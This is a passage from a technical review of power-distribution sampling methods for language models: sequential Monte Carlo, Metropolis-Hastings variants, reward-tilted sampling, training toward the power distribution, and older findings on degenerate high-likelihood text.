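The sampler can't revise tokens it has already generated. Each resampling left only about 14 distinct ancestors among the 64 particles, so after several rounds most of the survivors may share the same opening. The weights also contain no information about what comes next, so a particle that passes through an uncertain step may disappear before the confident part of its solution raises its relative weight. The MH sampler can still return to an early mistake, though it rarely does so in a long text.

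*Power-SMC* took 0.76 to 3.14 times as long as ordinary sampling across four models and four benchmarks, while the MH sampler took 10 to 43 times as long. The speedup of 7 to 40 times over the MH sampler is for Qwen2.5-7B alone, and the lower end falls to about 5 when the other three models are included. The 0.76 comes from GPQA, where responses must have been shorter than with ordinary sampling, because a step with 64 sequences cannot be faster than a step with one. *Power-SMC* needed little extra memory, at most 2.9 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-7B, because particles with the same ancestor share stored computations.

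It matched or beat the MH sampler in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH500 it won by 0.6 to 1.6 points, though the MH scores for three of the four models came from Karan and Du's paper. The largest gain was on GSM8k, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 87.6 percent, compared with 81.5 percent using MH. All three losses were on GPQA, by about a point or less.

### Revising text where the model is uncertain

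Zhou and colleagues keep the MH sampler but change where it cuts a response to revise it. Uniformly random cuts seldom fall early enough to undo a wrong choice of approach, so they aim the cuts at places where the model makes such choices. They look for these places using the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, and choose each cut with probability proportional to the fourth power of the increase in entropy from the previous token.

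If four successive tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.3 nats, the increases at the second, third and fourth are 0.1, 1.2 and 0. The sampler is then about 20,700 (12⁴) times as likely to cut at the third token as at the second. Using the entropy itself would give the fourth token almost as much weight as the third, although the uncertainty there may only be about wording.

The new ending changes the entropies, which changes the probability of choosing the same cut again. The acceptance ratio therefore includes an extra factor, the probability of this cut under the new text divided by its probability under the old text. This factor keeps the power distribution as the chain's stationary distribution.

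To check that jumps in entropy mark real decision points, the researchers regenerated MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several positions. At positions in the top tenth by entropy increase, 63 percent of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47 percent in the bottom tenth. The signal is useful but crude, since even regenerating from positions in the bottom tenth often led to different answers.

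They also prove that, in their simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions in a solution rather than its length in tokens. The proof assumes that entropy rises at every decision and nowhere else, and that the options at each decision are about equally good, but neither assumption holds exactly for real text.

On MATH500, the new cuts improved on uniform ones by 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by less than one point for Qwen3-8B-Base and the two Phi models. Zhou and colleagues also compared their sampler with best-of-N sampling, which used at least as many tokens and selected answers by average log-likelihood. Their sampler scored higher in all six comparisons with best-of-N at ordinary temperature and in five of six at low temperature, so extra computation alone does not explain the results.

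*Sample Where You Struggle* also uses entropy to save time. Its sampler skips revising a block if no token's entropy exceeds a threshold. More than half of the blocks in HumanEval responses had low entropy throughout. In the remaining blocks, the sampler restarts from positions at or just before uncertain tokens and generates five alternative endings at once.

Each ending has a weight $w_j$, the usual MH ratio of the new text to the current one. The sampler picks an ending with probability proportional to its weight and accepts it with probability

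$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{W}{W - w_j + 1}\right\}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i .$$

If one ending has weight 2 and the other four have weight 0.5 each, then $W$ is 4. After picking an ending, the sampler always accepts it if its weight is 2, and accepts it with probability 4/4.5, or about 0.89, if its weight is 0.5.

One version revises only the current block, so its compute grows linearly with response length. It ran 3.5 to 12.6 times as fast as an MH sampler in the same software, depending on the benchmark and threshold. A second version can also return to earlier blocks and ran 1.1 to 9.5 times as fast as the MH sampler. The second version did better in most of the mathematics and science comparisons, while the first did better on code.

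Unlike Zhou and colleagues' method, this sampler leaves out the correction for choosing positions unevenly, so it does not sample exactly from the power distribution, even in the long run. *Sample Where You Struggle* reports that restoring the correction would have changed most acceptance probabilities very little. The sampler also uses entropy to decide which blocks to skip, so it leaves a block alone when the model makes a mistake there with complete confidence.

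The published scores are the best over four thresholds, from single runs. A more reliable rerun with eight random seeds showed significant gains over the MH sampler on MATH500 at thresholds up to 0.4, and about equal accuracy on HumanEval and GPQA.

### Sequential Monte Carlo with a small draft model

A small model can also write the drafts, as in speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. At the first rejected token, the system discards the rest of the draft. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps every draft and weights it. Each drafted token multiplies its particle's weight by $p/q$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the large model and $q$ is its probability under the small one.

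The main experiments target the large model's ordinary distribution and measure speed. With a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for a 70-billion-parameter one, the system ran 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation and 2.36 times as fast as optimized speculative decoding. Accuracy stayed within 3 percent of the large model's.

Changing the weight to $p^\alpha/q$ makes the power distribution the target. Speculative decoding can't do this because its acceptance test requires normalized probabilities. Emara and colleagues report that power sampling with a 1B draft model and an 8B target model improved pass@1 on MATH500 by 10 percent. But the small model's proposals no longer have the variance-free property of temperature 1/α, and a high exponent magnifies every disagreement between the models. At α = 4, a token with probability 0.9 under the large model and 0.3 under the small one multiplies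 the weight by 2.2. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, it multiplies the weight by 0.00014, which all but eliminates the particle.

Emara and colleagues also show when extra particles add almost no time. In one of their examples, the processor can handle about 295 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Eight particles, each with 16 drafted tokens and one further token, use 136 of these, so there is room for two users but not three. By the same rough calculation, four users fit if each runs 64 particles that advance by one token. On a server whose processors are already full of requests, particle methods would lose much of their speed advantage.

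### Weighting by an outside reward

The same algorithms work for any tilted distribution $p(y)\Psi(y)$, where $\Psi$ is a positive score for the whole response. Setting $\Psi = p^{\alpha-1}$ gives the power distribution, while $\Psi = e^{r/\beta}$ gives the optimum of reinforcement learning with reward $r$ and a KL penalty, without any training. Sampling from such a distribution token by token requires the average of $\Psi$ over all possible continuations of a partial response, which is called the optimal twist. For the power distribution, the lookahead factor equals this average for each candidate token, up to a factor that depends only on the text already written.

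In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues applied this idea by training additional neural networks to predict the twist and using the predictions to guide the particles. According to *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that work focused on controlling toxic text, writing reviews with a given sentiment and filling in missing passages. Learned twists require training for each kind of target, but they avoid the trial continuations that Ji and colleagues generate for every new response.

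In 2024 Faria and colleagues also applied MH to an outside reward, an automatic estimate of translation quality. Their method, QUEST, samples machine translations from a distribution based on this estimate because a translation model's own likelihood is a poor guide to quality. They sampled instead of searching for the highest-scoring translation because an extreme score may only reflect a flaw in the metric.

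Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combine rewards with sharpening. They multiply a sharpened base distribution by rewards $\psi_t$ for the partial text at each step, and consider both per-token temperature and the power distribution as the sharpened part. If the sampler draws tokens at temperature 1/α, the weight update is

$$w_t = \psi_t \ \text{ for per-token temperature}, \qquad w_t = z_t\,\psi_t \ \text{ for the power distribution.}$$

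Suppose one particle continues a wrong solution confidently, with $z_t$ = 0.9, and another continues a correct solution less confidently, with $z_t$ = 0.5. Power sampling without a reward gives the wrong one more weight. If a reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.8, the weights for the power target become 0.09 and 0.40, so the correct solution now has the larger weight.

In practice, their algorithm uses the simpler weights, $w_t = \psi_t$, to generate blocks and resample them. It then selects duplicated particles with low rewards and uses MH steps to try to replace their latest blocks. These steps target the reward-weighted power distribution and use trial continuations to estimate future rewards. Because the two stages target different distributions, the final responses are not exact samples from either distribution.

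Power sampling uses only the base model's likelihoods, so its accuracy is evidence about the base model. A reward-tilted sampler also uses a reward model or a program that runs tests, which adds information about correctness. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much sharpening alone can achieve, even if the base model's weights are unchanged. The sampler is also affected by errors in the reward and works only where a usable reward exists.

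A reward given only at the end of a sequence cannot guide sampling before then unless the sampler looks ahead. For a reward of 1 or 0 used directly as Ψ, the optimal twist is the base model's chance of reaching a correct answer from the current text. If that chance is tiny, a practical number of particles or trials may produce no correct answers.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues report 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 87.8 percent on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.5 and 78.1 for *Power-SMC*. Their MATH500 score is also higher than that of Karan and Du's GRPO model, which scored 74.0 percent.

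### How the methods compare

The table gives the figures reported in each method's paper, so differences in software, prompts and grading affect the comparison. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

| Sampler | How it accounts for later text | Can it revise earlier text? | Reported speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MH, uniform cuts | compares complete endings | yes | 10–43 times as long as ordinary sampling | 70.6 |
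| Ji and colleagues | trial continuations | no | 2.5–11 times as fast as MH | 70.8 |
| *Power-SMC* | only through later resampling | no | 5–40 times as fast as MH | 71.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | compares complete endings | yes | same number of steps as MH | 71.9 |
| *Sample Where You Struggle*, local version | compares endings within a block | current block only | 3.5–12.6 times as fast as MH | 71.2 |
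| Emara and colleagues | only through later resampling | no | 5.2 times as fast as ordinary generation, without sharpening | — |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | rewards, plus trial continuations during revision | latest blocks only | — | 78.4 |

The five methods scored here that use only the model's likelihoods are within 1.3 points of each other, or about seven problems out of 500. Reported scores for the same method can differ by more. *Sample Where You Struggle* lists 74.2 percent for *Power-SMC* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, while the *Power-SMC* paper reports 76.1.

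Zhou and colleagues provide a fairer comparison of accuracy because they wrote their own versions of the competing samplers and averaged eight runs of each. Their MATH500 results were:

| Sampler | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| MH, uniform cuts | 73.1 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 49.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 78.9 | 69.8 | 79.3 | 49.8 |
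| Trial continuations | 78.2 | 70.4 | 79.7 | 49.3 |
| MH, cuts at entropy jumps | 79.0 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 49.7 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, the faster samplers beat the original one by 2 to 6 points. For the other two models, all four power samplers are within about a point of each other. On GPQA's science questions, neither sequential Monte Carlo nor trial continuations beat temperature 1/4 for either Qwen2.5 model, despite using more computation.

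## Tests of whether samplers reach the power distribution and whether reaching it helps

A sampler can raise accuracy without sampling accurately from the power distribution, because any method that discards unlikely text might help. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* therefore separates the ideal power distribution from the error caused by using a finite number of particles. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues looked for signs that three samplers had converged, compared samplers with simpler methods that keep the most likely text, and trained models directly toward the power distribution. They conclude that the samplers don't reach their target at realistic budgets and that the gains come from picking likely sequences. Their evidence is good on MATH500, but one of their trained models did better than every method of picking likely sequences.

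### Convergence diagnostics for three samplers

Talwar and colleagues ran the MH sampler for 400 steps and compared the chain with a hill climber. The hill climber uses the same acceptance rule without the correction for uneven proposals, so acceptance depends only on the texts' relative likelihood. As α rose, the two behaved more alike. The chain accepted almost only likelier text, and its log-likelihood stayed at a high level instead of fluctuating. Talwar and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the proposals. Each one replaces at least a block of tokens, so the old and new endings can differ by tens of nats. A proposal that is 20 nats worse is almost never accepted at α = 2 or α = 4, so the exponent hardly matters there.

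How much the correction matters depends on the proposal temperature. If proposals come from the unmodified model, the correction cancels one of the α powers of the likelihood ratio, leaving three at α = 4. But Karan and Du drew proposals at temperature 1/α, where acceptance depends only on how uncertain the model was about each next token in the old and new endings. At α = 4, a new ending whose next-token Rényi entropies add up to 5 nats more than the old one's has about a three in ten million chance of being accepted. So with these proposals the sampler also climbs, but toward text where the model was certain at each step, which is not always the most likely text.

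Climbing can be correct behavior, because at a high exponent the power distribution concentrates on a few responses and an accurate sampler would spend most of its time on them. A chain that stops moving may have reached one of them, or it may be stuck on a response that is only more probable than its neighbors. Starting chains from different responses would help to tell these cases apart, since any given response should appear equally often in every converged chain.

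*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* tries to free stuck chains by running a second chain at a lower exponent, where moves are easier, and periodically proposing that the two swap their texts. This is a standard technique called parallel tempering. If the sharp chain has exponent $\alpha_1$ and text $y_1$, and the flat chain has $\alpha_2$ and $y_2$, the usual rule accepts a swap with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \left(\frac{p(y_2)}{p(y_1)}\right)^{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}\right\}.$$

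The sharp chain therefore always accepts a likelier text from the flat chain. With exponents of 4 and 1, it accepts about 5 percent of texts whose log-probability is 1 nat lower than that of its current text.

Talwar and colleagues argue that the likeliest trial continuation dominates each lookahead estimate in Ji and colleagues' sampler, because the log-likelihoods of trials can differ by hundreds of nats. Suppose two equally likely candidate blocks have best trials with log-likelihoods of −60 and −75. The first block gets about 1,800 times the weight of the second at α = 1.5, and $e^{45}$ times the weight at α = 4. The sampler therefore picks the first block almost every time at either exponent, although the two power distributions could be quite different. This argument is based on the size of the terms, and it would be weaker for short continuations or ones with similar likelihoods.

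Talwar and colleagues tested Power-SMC more directly, running it with its original 64 particles and α = 4 and tracking the effective sample size between checks. The effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, so a few particles carried most of the weight by the time the sampler resampled. At the end of the response, the particles shared only six distinct prefixes.

The effective sample size falls so fast because a particle's log-weight is a sum over tokens, so small differences add up. If the log-weights of a large population follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the effective sample size is about $N e^{-\sigma^2}$. It drops from 64 to 8 when the variance is only log 8, or 2.1. If the steps are independent, this is a variance of 0.03 per token.

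Talwar and colleagues describe the sampler as using its full exponent from the first token. They do not mention the gradual increase over the first 100 tokens that *Power-SMC* introduced. In the original experiments, this increase nearly doubled the effective sample size at the first check. It can't prevent the effective sample size from falling later, because by then the exponent has reached its final value.

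They also plotted the log-likelihoods of samples for one MATH500 question at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. Samples from Power-SMC fell in the same narrow band at all three exponents, whereas samples from the power distribution should become likelier as α rises. Particles with shared ancestors resemble each other, so a narrow band within one population doesn't show how much the sampler's answers vary between runs. The band also hardly moved with α, which is a better sign that Power-SMC wasn't reaching the power distribution, though one question is weak evidence.

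The samplers' authors do not seem to have replied directly by early December 2026. But *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of *Power-SMC*'s five authors, had already described a similar weakness in September. It points out that the effective sample size measures only how evenly the weight is spread, so 64 identical responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 64. Ordinary resampling restores the effective sample size by making copies, which leaves fewer separate lines of reasoning.

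Their remedy, Chopthin, is an existing resampling rule that allows unequal weights as long as the largest is at most about 5.8 times the smallest. It splits heavy particles, leaves moderate ones unchanged, and randomly drops some light ones, raising the weights of the light ones it keeps to compensate. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a population of 32 particles ended with an average of 15.2 distinct responses, compared with 13.0 under the usual rule. The improvement is modest, and it was measured at α = 2, where the weights are less extreme than at α = 4.

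### Keeping the likeliest text instead

If the samplers work by finding likely text, a method that searches for likely text without weights or acceptance ratios should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried three such methods, all at temperature 1/4. Two are ordinary best-of-N, one choosing by total log-likelihood and the other by average log-likelihood. The third, best-of-N with resampling, generates 16 responses in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-likelihood so far and copies them to make 16 again.

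The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each response limited to 1,564 tokens. Power-RLOO is their trained model, which the next part explains.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
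| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500 with the base model, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and best-of-N with resampling scored 6.9 points higher. The second method is cruder, but it achieved 92 percent of Power-SMC's gain with the base model and about 80 percent with Phi. With the base model, ordinary best-of-N achieved a little over half of the gain when it chose responses by average log-likelihood, and none when it chose by total log-likelihood. Resampling also uses the total, but it mostly compares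 partial responses with the same number of tokens, so short responses have less of an advantage. That probably explains much of the difference.

These results show that the exact weights of Power-SMC matter little on MATH500. Best-of-N with resampling is close to sequential Monte Carlo, since both discard weak partial responses and put the freed computation into stronger ones. The results therefore don't show that drawing a few complete responses and keeping the most likely one is always enough. Zhou and colleagues' MH sampler also usually beat ordinary best-of-N. Searching for likely text during generation seems to work better than choosing among finished responses, whether or not the search follows the power distribution.

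On GPQA, Power-SMC scored within 1.4 points of low-temperature sampling for all three models, and best-of-N with resampling scored 1.7 to 2.9 points below low-temperature sampling.

A variant of the MH sampler also suggests that the gain comes from search. Tomihari and Sato changed the sampler to accept a proposal only if it was likelier than the current text, which corresponds to an infinite exponent. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this variant scored 72.8 percent, compared with 71.4 for the normal sampler at α = 4. The difference is within the noise of four runs, but the gain clearly didn't depend on the random acceptances that are meant to make the sampler match its target distribution.

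In the same experiments, a single response sampled at temperature 1/4 was correct 68.3 percent of the time. Choosing the response with the highest average log-likelihood from four such samples raised accuracy to 75.6 percent. One run of the MH sampler, which takes much more compute, reached 71.4 percent, and choosing among four MH responses in the same way reached 74.2 percent.

However, higher average likelihood can't explain why the MH responses were more often correct than those sampled at temperature 1/4. The MH responses had an average log-likelihood of −0.077 per token under the base model, slightly lower than the −0.061 for temperature 1/4. The low-temperature average varied by about 0.015 between runs, so the two figures may not really differ.

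Ahmadi and colleagues found that a high weight in Power-SMC does not reliably indicate a correct answer. The standard method draws one particle according to the final weights and returns it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, switching the resampling rule to Chopthin while still drawing by weight raised accuracy only from 77.0 to 78.0 percent. Returning the most common answer among the distinct responses instead raised it to 81.4 percent. Voting matched or beat drawing by weight in 28 of 30 comparisons across three models, five benchmarks and both resampling rules. An answer chosen by vote is not a sample from the power distribution, and Ahmadi and colleagues do not claim it is.

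Their baseline scores are also less favorable to power sampling than the original paper's results. For Qwen3-4B, a model already tuned for reasoning, ordinary sampling beat Power-SMC on four of the five benchmarks, scoring 82.0 percent against 79.0 on MATH500 and 39.9 against 29.8 on GPQA. Power-SMC did better only on HumanEval, with 71.3 percent against 63.4.

### Training a model toward the power distribution

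Samplers that converge poorly can't show whether the power distribution is worth reaching. One way to find out is to train a model to match the distribution, since the model can learn the lookahead during training and then generate text with the usual amount of compute.

Shih and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 with long-horizon temperature scaling. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on text weighted by

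$$w(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha-1}.$$

If the text comes from the base model, weighting it this way turns it into a sample from the power distribution, which the copy learns to imitate. In practice they used ordinary training text in place of the model's own samples, which made training about three times as fast for language models.

The weights become unmanageable at high exponents. If two texts differ by 5 nats in log-probability, their weights at α = 4 differ by a factor of 3.3 million, and the more likely text would dominate training. Shih and colleagues therefore capped the weights, looked only a few tokens ahead and kept the temperature close to 1. For GPT-2, they used a temperature of 0.95, or α = 1.05, and a lookahead of eight tokens. At that exponent, a 5-nat difference changes the weight by only 30 percent.

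"Long Horizon Temperature Scaling" tested its trained GPT-2 models on 1,400 multiple-choice analogies. In one version, three of the four options started with the same word, which is where per-token temperature should do worst. With greedy decoding, the largest GPT-2 improved from 29.0 to 31.7 percent on this version. The reported 10 percent improvement is this difference as a share of the original score. The smallest GPT-2 fell from 27.5 to 23.0 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Training at temperature 0.9 also lowered MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.76 to 0.41. Because the exponent was mild and the horizon short, these results give little evidence about α = 4 over whole solutions.

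Power-RLOO, which Talwar and colleagues introduced, does aim for α = 4. It uses reinforcement learning with the base model's log-likelihood as the reward, whose optimum is the power distribution. For a trained model $q$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha) - \log Z_\alpha .$$

Computing the left side requires only responses from the trained model and their probabilities under both models. For each token, the method adds up the costs from that point to the end of the response and subtracts the average for the other responses in the batch. It then makes a token more probable if its total is below that average. The method is called RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", because it builds on the REINFORCE algorithm and leaves the current response out of the average.

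The model always samples at temperature 1/α, so training starts from per-token temperature and only has to add the lookahead that per-token temperature lacks. A small set of added weights, called an adapter, provides this lookahead by adding $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \zeta_t(s)$, up to a constant, to the score of each candidate token $s$. At the start of training, the penalty at each step is α − 1 times the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, so tokens that lead into uncertain text become less probable.

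In the earlier three-response example with α = 2, the first step adds a penalty of 0.679 whichever token the model draws. The second step adds no penalty after *a* but adds 0.693 after *b*, so training favors *a*. The average total penalty is 1.107 at the start, and −log *Z* is 1.049, so the initial KL divergence from the power distribution is 0.059 nats. The adapter removes this divergence by raising the score of *a* by 0.347 relative to *b*, which doubles the odds of *a* at temperature 1/2.

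Talwar and colleagues trained each model in four stages, at α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. Each stage had 200 steps with 320 responses per step, for a total of 256,000 responses per model. They trained each model with a single random seed.

Power-RLOO improved the instruction-tuned Qwen model on both benchmarks. The model scored 78.4 percent on MATH500, 1.5 points above Power-SMC, and 41.0 percent on GPQA, 5.2 points above Power-SMC, or about ten questions. On Phi, Power-RLOO beat low temperature by 1.9 points on MATH500 but scored 3 points below Power-SMC, and it made no difference on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-N with average likelihood beat even Power-RLOO on GPQA, but Power-RLOO scored higher in their results for both models that completed training.

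With the base Qwen model, training collapsed toward very short responses, so that model has no score. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the power distribution's bias toward short text. They think instruction tuning protected the other two models by making their response lengths harder to change, and that Power-SMC and best-of-N avoid the collapse only because they never get close to the power distribution.

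The collapse fits that explanation but doesn't prove that short responses dominate the power distribution for this model. Power-RLOO minimizes a KL divergence that can be small even when the model leaves out a large part of the power distribution. If half the power distribution consisted of bare answers and half of full solutions, a model that reproduced only the bare answers would have a KL divergence of just log 2, or 0.69 nats. The training loss also doesn't show how close a model is to the power distribution. When the loss falls, the KL divergence falls by the same amount, but calculating its absolute size from the loss requires $Z_\alpha$, which is unknown.

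Getting closer to the power distribution therefore seems to have helped one model, done little for another and ruined a third. The improvement on GPQA is the best evidence that the distribution has some value beyond picking likely text, because no method of picking came within four points of it. But that improvement comes from one model and one seed, and training may also have changed the model in ways unrelated to the target.

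### Power self-distillation

Tomihari and Sato used a simpler method, which they call power self-distillation. They ran the MH sampler once on a set of training problems, stored its responses and fine-tuned the base model to imitate them. This uses no correct answers or external reward. The training problems were 500 MATH problems outside MATH500 for mathematics, 420 problems from a separate benchmark for programming, and 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set for science.

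Generating the responses for each dataset and model took more than a day on one GPU, but training took less than an hour. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

| Model and benchmark | Base, ordinary sampling | Base, MH power sampling | Distilled, ordinary sampling | Distilled, temperature 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 50.8 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
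| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 41.0 | 70.6 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.6 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 54.9 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 10.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 24.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 22.3 | 30.9 | 26.8 | 29.2 |

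The distilled model beat the base model with ordinary sampling in every row, and at low temperature it often matched the MH sampler with a small fraction of the compute per answer. The gain is smaller when compared with the base model at low temperature. That baseline scores 68.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Distillation added 3.9 points at low temperature, but the distilled model scored below the baseline with ordinary sampling. The base model's 10 percent on GPQA is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer, and most of the improvement there only brought the score up to chance.

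The distilled student did not show the collapse that Talwar and colleagues saw, probably because it trained on the MH sampler's responses, which are not especially short, rather than on the power distribution itself. The gains are therefore good evidence that distillation can build the sampler's benefit into a model's weights, but they can't show that the benefit comes from the power distribution. A second student trained on low-temperature responses, or on the most likely of several responses, would have been a useful control.

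The theory gives only weak guarantees about an imperfect student. Tomihari and Sato prove that the student's accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ below the power distribution's, where KL is the divergence from the power distribution to the student. At 0.02 nats, this allows a loss of up to ten percentage points. At 2 nats, which is small for a response of several hundred tokens, the bound is 100 percentage points and rules nothing out.

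They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using its log-likelihood as the reward. With a KL penalty of β = 0.33, the theoretical optimum is close to the power distribution with α = 4. The model trained with this penalty scored 49.9 percent on MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 69.9 percent at low temperature, compared with 50.8 and 68.3 percent for the untrained model. Weaker penalties of 0.10 and 0.04 made little difference. Training toward the same theoretical optimum can thus produce very different models, depending on how close training gets to it.

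### Rewarding confidence without labels

A related family of methods rewards the model for being confident, without checking its answers. Two examples from 2025 are Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, and RENT, by Prabhudesai and colleagues. Both rewards, as He and colleagues write them, are averages over the tokens of a response. Intuitor's reward, called self-certainty, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's next-token distribution. RENT's reward is the negative entropy of that next-token distribution. Both are high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

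Early results were encouraging. Talwar and colleagues cite Intuitor as matching RLVR on the kind of task it trained on. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a 2026 survey, reports significant reasoning gains from RENT but warns that badly calibrated confidence can reinforce errors. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy helps only if the base model already gives good solutions enough probability and is more confident when it is right. Over longer training, it can make the model overconfident and degrade its reasoning.

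He et al. compared five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. Rewarding low average entropy or high average log-likelihood led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty or agreement with the majority answer led to a slower decline. Tuning the settings postponed the decline, but even the most stable run with the majority reward collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

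Over 600 steps with the majority reward, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but in runs on 512 or more, the reward began to rise while accuracy fell. He and his colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-likelihood. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

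Later methods improve accuracy more with the same kind of signal, but have a similar weakness. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) give a frozen copy of the model a solution that reached the majority answer, then train the model to match the copy's next-token probabilities. On 83 competition problems without labels, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 66.0 to 76.5 percent. Training with a reward for low entropy over the meanings of answers reached 69.6 percent, and GRPO with the correct answers reached 71.7 percent after 60 steps and 79.6 percent after 180. But where the majority was confidently wrong, training made the model worse.

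## Measurements of when likely text is correct and when it is degenerate

Power sampling, best-of-N by likelihood and training on a model's own confidence all favor text to which the model assigns high probability, so they can help only where likely text is also good. Several years before power sampling, researchers studying translation and open-ended writing tested the link between likelihood and quality and found that quality rises with likelihood only up to a point. The most likely text was often repetitive, cut short or empty.

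### The most likely text in older models

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with at least three repeats of the same phrase.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive passages |
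|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% |

Human writing is much less predictable than the output of greedy decoding or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, so once the model starts repeating a phrase, it becomes more likely to continue. When beam search used 64 or more beams, the model usually stopped right after the prompt.

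Beam search can miss the most likely text, so that text might still have been good. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ruled this out for translation by using an exact search. Adding a token can only lower a text's log-likelihood, so their search could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8 percent of 2,169 English sentences, the most likely German translation was empty. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1. Beam search did well partly because it missed the most likely translation for more than half of the sentences.

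Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the most likely reply of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. That reply was empty for 70.7 percent of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on complete replies, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. Post-training had thus removed much of this problem, but Alpaca's most likely reply to another 46 instructions was a placeholder for missing output, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Newer models may do better, since their developers train them on many more complete replies.

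Quality can also fall at the highest likelihoods when all texts have the same length. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate 30-token continuations from GPT-2. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. For an opening about an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, and one that ended up repeating the opening had a log-likelihood of −14.

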